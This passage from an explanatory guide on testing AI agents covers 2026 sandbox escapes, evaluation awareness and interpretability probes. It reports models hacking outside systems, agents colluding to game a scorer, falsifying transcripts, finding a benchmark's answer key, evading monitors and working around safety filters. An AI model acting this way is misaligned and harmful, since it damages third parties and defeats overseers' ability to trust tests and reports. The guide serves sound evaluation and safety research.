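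The inspector first has to rule out a fault in the test. In one of the Claude incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the exercise. The abort command didn't work because of a mistake in the test setup. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. This was still a failure by the model, but a working abort command would probably have prevented the break-in.

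A recorded failure also lets investigators test explanations. They replay the transcript up to a chosen moment, change one detail, and let the model continue many times. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In unmodified replays, it accessed the company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore seems to have depended on whether it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the company was real.

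Replaying a model's decision can also show that a good outcome was lucky. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, and Anthropic's July report gave this as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later replayed the moment, the model stopped in only about 5% of attempts.

### How realistic the simulation has to be

A simulation can give misleading results because it is too tidy. Invented quotations may have no typing errors, and simulated suppliers may answer every email within a minute. To make the test more realistic, the inspector can reuse the hospital's past orders or run the agent alongside the hospital's buyers for a few months. In a parallel run, the agent would see each real order as it came in, but its payments would go to the dummy bank. It still couldn't negotiate with real suppliers, so the trial wouldn't show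 how it might behave with them.

A trial made up of single short orders could also miss drift that develops over a long run. The Claude runs that led to break-ins each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In replays, a reminder to stay within the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns. Anthropic is now adding tests that run for thousands of turns.

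Tests of serious harm are the hardest to interpret, because the harm can't be real. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, every time a model did something severely harmful, it treated at least part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. Anthropic had in fact simulated all of it. Such a model might behave better towards real people, in which case the test overstates the danger. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated while it was attacking real systems, so the test may instead have reproduced the same fault. The simulated runs alone can't show which explanation is right.

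The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has dealt with this by making some of its tests less contained. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in one such test, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and thinks they did no real harm. These tests gave AISI more realistic evidence, but outsiders who had not agreed to take part bore some of the risk.

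### Sandboxes that failed in 2026

At the AI companies, by contrast, models reached the internet in tests that were supposed to be closed.

| Company | Models | How they could reach the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | They exploited an unknown flaw in a service inside the sandbox | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, and one other service |
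| Anthropic | Four Claude models | A configuration error left access open | Broke into outside systems in four separate incidents |
| Google | Gemini | Access was open by mistake | Broke into three companies' systems |
| Meta | Muse Spark | A configuration error left access open | Broke into one company's systems |

The main difference between these cases, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), is that OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, whereas at Anthropic and Meta the barrier was missing because of a mistake.

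OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs began using a shared internal service to leave notes for one another, and an internal team saw some of this activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm that responders traced to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company closed the paths it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion.

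*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into giving them better scores. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to look for a way to cheat. The agents also anticipated a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one.

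All four Claude incidents occurred in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions wrongly said there was no internet access, and they didn't list the permitted targets. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet was real, then concluded that it probably wasn't.

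Google's three cases happened in May, also in tests run by Irregular. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Google's head of security engineering said that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had entered a real company's system, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Less is known about Meta's case. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that a Meta spokesperson blamed a configuration error by Irregular. The spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that a full retrospective would follow.

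### What the investigators could examine

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. They couldn't question the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and their remit excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

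METR had far too much to read, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work, expects that others remain, and could not rule out that the agents had misled it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice.

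Anthropic had more access to its own models, yet its first conclusions were wrong in important ways. In July it described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, partly because the models had written that everything was simulated. By September it had tested that explanation for Mythos 5 by showing separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment about roughly 1% of it during the run. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, as well as to the open connection.

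The first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further cases of similar severity. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

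The transcripts were good evidence of what the models did, but much weaker evidence of what they believed. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Sifakis criticises current evaluations for judging such properties mainly by behaviour. These incidents support that criticism, though careful behavioural experiments did expose a mistaken explanation.

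### What this means for other sandboxes

The incidents weaken the case for relying on a sandbox as the only barrier. In the Claude cases, the model was told that it had no internet access when it did, which made real systems easier to mistake for part of the test. No one noticed the break-ins quickly, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected them. Anthropic says that checking every connection before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped. It now has monitors that halt a run if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so better isolation alone wouldn't have prevented that case.

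The incidents also give reasons to trust test results less. Agents that share answers and tools aren't independent trials, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply even to a thousand of their scores. An agent may have cheated to get a good score. Tests may also find no misbehaviour because they leave out the situation that would trigger it. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, because none of them included a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

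Small differences between test results can matter too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without extra training in respecting boundaries. The version without the extra training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the training a mistake.

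The purchasing agent's sandbox can be much simpler than these, because ordering gloves doesn't require hacking tools. Before the first trial, the inspector should try to connect to the outside from inside the sandbox and confirm that every attempt fails. The sandbox shouldn't contain the real bank key, so that an escaped agent still couldn't pay anyone. The inspector should also start each trial from a fresh copy, with no storage shared between copies, and keep the logs where the agent can't write to them. If the logs and the dummy bank's records don't match on a payment, the inspector should find out why before counting that trial as a pass.

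## Can a model be tested if it can tell that it is being tested?

The error rate an inspector measures on trial orders applies to real orders only if the agent treats both the same way, and an agent that recognises the trial may not. The purchasing agent's sandbox contains many clues that the orders aren't real, such as suppliers nobody has heard of, a stock database with no history, and a manager who answers emails within seconds. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness", a term that doesn't imply the model is conscious.

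A model's ability to recognise a test makes the result misleading only if recognising the test changes the model's behaviour. Evidence that models can recognise tests, or that they mention doing so, doesn't establish that their behaviour changes. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and carry on exactly as before.

### Can models tell?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their benchmark has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as chats that people had shared and sessions with coding agents. The model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it. Some questions are direct, such as whether the conversation was a test, and others are less direct, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. The model's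 score for the transcript is the share of its answers that point to a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can be close to useless on another.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well each model's scores separate test transcripts from real ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, which are probably better at telling tests from real use too.

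Li and colleagues also found a fault in earlier measurements. Researchers usually collect their examples of real use from a mixture of models, but the model that wrote a transcript affects how real it looks. Real-use transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT and 0.60 for Gemini, and every judge found the Claude transcripts the most realistic. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. This can change which model appears most aware. The benchmark includes a correction, but the range of 0.76 to 0.89 was calculated before that correction, so small differences between models mean little.

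Some apparent awareness of being tested is only recognition of a format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models, of which 24 did better than chance at recognizing tests. The best scored 0.714, below the 0.819 that people had scored in an earlier study. They then varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The score of Gemma 2 9B, one of the better models, fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it had been labelling anything that looked like an exam question as a test.

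A model that can identify transcripts of tests when asked may never consider whether it is being tested during its ordinary work, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on awareness. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. There is also some evidence that models recognize tests without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. The sentences mentioned a test on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

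### Do they say so?

Developers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having a second model search its written reasoning for remarks about tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At Astra's highest level of reasoning effort, the rate was 50.6%.

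Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. In one task, for example, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. That would look like a great improvement without the awareness figures. Anthropic had drawn a similar conclusion about Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It withheld the full results of a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because the model's responses often included remarks that the scenarios were tests.

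Anthropic's models show no steady trend in spoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic reported significantly more of it in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, than in earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, reported levels in line with their predecessors.

A low rate of unprompted mentions is hard to interpret, because a model may stop mentioning tests without getting any worse at recognising them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI's results for two Claude models. When AISI asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted in 11.0% of runs, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%.

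The Fable 5.1 card gives an example of a model recognizing a test without saying so. In a simulated conversation spanning many months, a user had become dependent on the model, which kept encouraging the user to see friends and a therapist. Although nobody mentioned a test, Anthropic's translation of the model's activations described the exchange as a graded exercise at several points, long before the model briefly raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning.

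To study silent recognition, researchers need to know when it happens. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to signal it, using 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to leave both the sign and any mention of tests out of its reasoning. It then put § in almost all its answers to multiple-choice exams and in 5% of its answers to harmful requests from a safety test. The researchers also tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, but none of the three kinds of tool they used did so reliably. The best had a median AUROC of 0.72 across four sets of prompts and was near chance on one of them.

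### Does their behaviour change?

A model can tell that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. One question was so oddly specific that the model guessed it came from a benchmark. It then worked out which benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

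Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of cause and effect. OpenAI and Apollo edited the written reasoning of models in tests of scheming, meaning covert action against the wishes of the people in charge. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour became more common when the edits suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation, and less common when the edits inserted thoughts about being tested. Training against scheming had also made the models more aware of tests, so some of the training's apparent success may have come from that awareness.

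Other experiments have found much smaller effects. Knecht and colleagues, whose work Donnelly and colleagues summarise, also inserted and removed remarks about tests, but the answers of open reasoning models barely changed. Both teams edited the reasoning, so the results probably differ because of the models or because the other team measured covert action while Knecht and colleagues measured answers. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely separated tests from real use but had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

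Averages may also hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B risky requests and sorted its remarks about being tested. In some runs it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and in others its willingness to respect limits. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of ability. To check whether these suspicions affected compliance, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted such remarks into the reasoning of runs that had none. Ten of the 11 remarks moved compliance in the expected direction.

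A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its surroundings aren't real. Anthropic's reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found cases in which the model complied with a request even though its activations indicated that it believed the setting was fake and the test was whether it would refuse. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and monitors had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common this behavior is. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model acted maliciously against outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises whose instructions didn't mention the internet, and it often considered that it might be in a simulation. AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions.

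Telling a model that a situation is real can make it comply with fewer harmful requests, as can telling it that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. This rate fell to 13.2% when they wrote in the prompt that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they wrote that the situation was real. Across all their experiments, a model's skill at recognising tests was a poor predictor of most of the other things they measured.

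The evidence from robot control is weaker but closer to practical work. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which following an innocent instruction would cause harm, such as making a buffer solution from two stock bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, simulated tests make this model look safer than it is.

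But this is only a correlation, and the setting may explain part of it. Suspicion was more common when the models gave a single answer (19% of episodes with visible reasoning) than when they controlled a robot step by step (6%). DeepSeek also acted unsafely in only 2% of episodes in a chat, compared with 80% when it controlled the simulated arm. Alt doesn't see a systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then continued, "But the eval probably wants the pour done," and poured the bleach into the acid.

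### How much a pass is worth

The effect on an inspector's conclusions can be large even if few models behave this way. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is untrustworthy, and that a trustworthy agent always passes the trial. If an untrustworthy agent would pass only 5% of the time, then after a pass the chance that the agent is untrustworthy falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.6%.

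If an untrustworthy agent would recognise the trial and behave well often enough to pass 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.09/0.99, or about 9%, so the hospital learns almost nothing from a pass.

More trials of the same kind don't solve this. If half of all untrustworthy agents recognise the sandbox and always behave well in it, and the rest pass any one trial 5% of the time, one pass lowers the hospital's figure from 10% to 5.5%. A hundred more lower it only to 5.3%, because the agents that recognise the sandbox pass every time. To get below 1% after one pass, the inspector would need a trial that no more than about 4% of untrustworthy agents recognise and behave well in. No current method can show that a trial meets this standard, though several can improve a trial.

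### More realistic trials

One remedy is to remove the clues that give the test away. In early versions of SayDo, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before the hazard. The hospital's inspector could place a tempting offer from a supplier amid a week of routine orders. The inspector could then check the result with EvalDetectBench's method, by mixing trial transcripts with records of real orders and asking several models to tell them apart.

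If other models cannot tell the tests from real use, that is encouraging but may not last, since newer models have been better at it. The agent may also notice something that the other models miss. The most important tests are the hardest to make realistic, because an easy opportunity to do something terrible is itself a clue. AISI simulated its hacking exercises carefully, but Astra still sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies.

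### Replaying real work

An inspector can reuse real situations instead of inventing them. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one in the usual scaffold. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

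OpenAI also tested whether a judge could tell replayed runs from the originals. When shown a replayed run by Astra beside the original, the judge picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's advantage, but the exclusion couldn't catch awareness that didn't appear in the models' reasoning.

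Astra's higher rate may be partly a side effect of the method. Astra was continuing conversations that other models had begun, and Li and colleagues found that replacing up to nine messages at the end of a transcript didn't remove the traces of the model that wrote the rest. Replay also covers only situations that have already come up. The hospital could replay last year's orders, including any from a shortage, but they wouldn't show how the agent responds to a kind of bribe that no supplier has tried yet. OpenAI likewise treats its result as evidence about its own employees' use of Codex more than about the public's.

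### Comparing trials with monitored use

Once the agent is placing real orders, the hospital can compare them with the trial orders. If Supplier A won 30% of the trial orders but wins 45% of real ones with similar prices and stock levels, the inspector should find out why. The hospital could begin with small orders and have a buyer check each one.

Developers do this on a larger scale. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance or long-running deception.

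With this remedy, the harm may come before the discovery. The remedy also depends on the monitor. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, and just learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write less. Months of real use may not include the rare situation that triggers the behaviour, and an agent that knows a buyer checks every order may treat the whole period as another test.

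### Suppressing the signal

An inspector with white-box access can change a model's activations during a test to look more like those in real use, a technique called steering. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering made the model behave during tests as it did with real users. This is a good demonstration because the researchers knew what the model would do in real use, which inspectors of ordinary models don't know.

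Donnelly and colleagues tried steering on their model with the telltale sign. They also tried simply telling it that it wasn't in a test.

| Prompts | Answers with the sign, no change | After steering towards real use | After telling the model it isn't a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
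| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering nearly removed the sign where the model had only occasionally suspected a test, but had little effect on exam questions, where the clues were strongest. The plain statement worked everywhere. However, this model had learned from its documents to connect the sign with evaluation, and the statement may have changed what it wrote without changing everything it had recognised. An ordinary model might also find such a statement suspicious.

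Even when steering suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, it may suppress the wrong part. Zhuang and Aranguri found that a model can remark on being tested less often overall while its remarks about safety tests, which matter most for refusals, stay as frequent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six open models, internal representations, statements and responses to steering can be inconsistent with one another. An inspector should therefore not treat a drop in remarks about tests as proof that steering has worked. A change in behaviour under steering also does not by itself show how the model behaves in real use, since the altered activations may affect the model in other ways.

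### Narrowing the claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evaluators also claim less. They define the Evaluation Differential for a behaviour as

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is how often the behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and P_D is how often it occurs on the same tasks in conditions like real use. Suppose one agent unfairly favours a supplier in none of the trial orders and 60% of the real ones, while another does so in 30% of both. Over an equal mixture of trial and real orders, both agents score 30%, although the first has an ED of −60 points and the second an ED of zero. An average score therefore can't reveal the gap, however many runs go into it.

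The size of the gap between behavior in tests and in real use determines which claims a test result can support. In an example by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If other experiments indicate an ED of −20 points, meaning that the model schemes 20 points less often in tests than in use, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the model passed the test. If the test had instead made scheming more likely than real use does, 5% would be a valid upper limit.

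To estimate the gap, an auditor runs the same tasks under both conditions, then removes suspected clues one at a time to see which affect the behaviour. This requires a believable imitation of real use, so it has the same problems as realistic trials and replay. Some tests, such as elaborate scenarios about sabotage, have no counterpart in real use, and under the proposal the auditor labels the claim "undetermined". Developers could also train a model to ignore the clues that auditors are known to look for. So far, Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied the method only to published incidents, none of which included a full comparison between tests and real use.

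The proposal does not affect the presence claim or the payment limit for the purchasing agent. The error rate counts only as a rate "in trial conditions" until the hospital has compared it with real orders. The proposal most weakens the claim that the agent has no hidden preference, because a deceptive agent would suppress such a preference during a trial.

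## What can interpretability tools show about a model's internals?

If the purchasing agent behaves well in trials but later favours a supplier, the cause may already be in the model's weights during the trials, and an inspector with white-box access can look for it there. Interpretability tools are fairly good at showing what information a model holds at a given moment, but much less reliable at explaining why it acted as it did.

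### Why nobody can read weights like code

A reader of the scaffold can search for the word "supplier" and find the lines that deal with suppliers. A neural network usually has no neuron (a single unit of the network) that deals specifically with suppliers. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and most features (properties of the text that the model represents) involve many neurons at once.

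The leading explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction, a pattern across many neurons. Take a network with only two neurons that has to keep track of gloves, syringes and masks. It could use these directions:

gloves = (1, 0), syringes = (−0.5, 0.87), masks = (−0.5, −0.87).

A feature's score measures how strongly it is present, and is calculated by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. If an order mentions only gloves, the activation is (1, 0). The scores are 1 for gloves and −0.5 for each of the others, so treating negative scores as zero gives the right answer. But the first neuron alone can't distinguish an order of syringes from an order of masks, because its value is −0.5 for both. If an order mentions gloves and syringes together, the activation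 is (0.5, 0.87) and both scores fall to 0.5. The scheme therefore works best when few features are present at once.

Larger networks have room for many more features. A model the size of the hospital's might compute about 8,000 numbers for each token at each layer. Two random directions in a space of 8,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1%, so the model can represent far more than 8,000 features with little interference.

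The model doesn't come with a list of these directions, so researchers have to find them. Few now expect to decode a whole model this way, and the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned to narrower practical questions, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) and Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

### Probes

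A probe looks for one property that the inspector has chosen in advance, such as whether an answer is deceptive. It takes an activation h and returns a probability

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, w · h is the multiply-and-add score from the example above, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, and an algorithm adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for deceptive answers and close to 0 for honest ones. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for the deceptive examples minus the average for the honest ones.

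Running a probe takes very little compute, about 8,000 multiplications per token compared with about 70 billion for the hospital's model. The main danger is that a probe learns whatever separates the training examples. If all the deceptive examples were about money, it may have learned to detect money rather than deception, so researchers test it on examples unlike those it was trained on.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on simple honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still judged the probe inadequate as a robust defence. They tested only deception that researchers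 already knew how to provoke, so less familiar kinds might be harder to catch.

More recent probes are meant to detect reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three agent tests. This count is broad and includes examples such as copying a solution from memory.

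Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple invented code examples. To check what the direction represented, its researchers looked for internet text that scored highly on it. One passage described computer makers who design machines to be fast only during a speed test, and another described a program that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in a barely visible signal. Neither passage resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents a general idea of gaming a measure. But both describe cheating by someone else, so a probe based on this direction might also raise an alarm when a model merely reads about cheating, such as in an email warning the hospital of supplier fraud.

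Goodfire found that its probes caught hacks that a model reading the written reasoning had missed. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) also look for signs of hacking while the model is still writing, because the final output may not reveal it. By contrast, the LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which the hacks were mostly lazy and visible in the output, so an ordinary check could find them. Cleverer hacks almost never appeared during training. These results are compatible, because a probe is most useful when the output shows no obvious hack or when there is too much output for people or models to read.

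### When most alarms are false

A probe's error rates alone don't show how often its alarms are right. Suppose one order in 10,000 involves unfair favouritism, and a probe catches 95% of those orders and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Out of a million orders, the probe catches 95 of the 100 unfair ones and raises 9,999 false alarms on the rest. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, or about one in a hundred.

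The same probe's alarms would be far more reliable where the problem is common. If half of 1,000 runs involved reward hacking, the low end of Goodfire's range, the probe would raise 475 correct alarms and five false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct.

Whether the false alarms are manageable depends on how many there are. A hospital that places 10,000 orders a year would get about 100 alarms, or two a week, and a buyer could check them all. A company with a million orders a day would get 10,000 alarms a day and would need a second, slower check. If that check had the same error rates as the probe, and their errors were unrelated, about 47% of the orders that both flagged would really be unfair. But the errors may well be related, because the same misleading wording could fool both.

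### Sparse autoencoders

An inspector can train a probe only for a property they have thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to find a model's features without any labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. It first calculates a strength for each item,

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ),

and then rebuilds the activation from those strengths,

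ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. A standard version learns all the values of W and b by minimising

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The feature directions have a fixed length, because training could otherwise shrink the second term by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

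The two-neuron example illustrates the second term. The activation (0.5, 0.87) equals one unit of gloves plus one of syringes. It also equals two units of gloves, two of syringes and one of masks, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. Both combinations rebuild the activation perfectly, but the first has a penalty of 2λ and the second 5λ, so training favours the first.

The output is a list of numbers, such as a strength of 3.1 for feature 31,402. A person or another model then reads the texts where that feature is strongest and labels it. The label is a guess, and someone might label a feature "gloves" because it is strong in glove brochures when it responds to marketing language. To check the label, the inspector can predict which new texts should activate the feature, or change the feature's strength and see what the model does.

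Even with good labels, the list of features may be incomplete. If favouritism was rare in the text used to train the autoencoder, the autoencoder may not have learned a feature for it. The reconstruction is also never perfect, and the part it leaves out could be important.

### Steering and ablation

A probe or an autoencoder can show that a model has some information, but not that the model uses it. The agent surely has information about which supplier sent a quotation, because it has to name the supplier on the order. To find out whether the supplier's identity affects the agent's choice, an inspector has to intervene.

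Ablation removes a feature. If u is a direction of length one, the inspector replaces the activation h with

h − (h · u)u,

which has no component along u, and lets the model continue. Steering, the technique that researchers used to suppress test-awareness, adds a direction. A common form is

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where Δ is the direction and α sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's own size. As a control, the inspector repeats the experiment with a random direction of the same size, since any large enough disturbance will change what a model does.

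At the hospital, the inspector could take the average activation on Supplier A's quotations and subtract the average on other suppliers' quotations. The inspector could then ablate the resulting direction and rerun last year's orders. Suppose Supplier A's share falls from 90% to 40%, while ablating random directions has no such effect. Then something represented in that direction contributed to the choices. It might be Supplier A's name or its delivery record, since the averages would have included both.

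If the share doesn't change, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information in other layers or at other tokens. Strong steering can cause a misleading change, because it can put the model in a state that no real input would produce.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Some tools translate activations into language. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an activation from a middle layer, as if no layers remained, and produces a list of likely next words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, which picks out concepts that a model is close to putting into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, and the lens averages many of these tables. *Circuits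 Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports a version that discards groups of activations with poor results. In early tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

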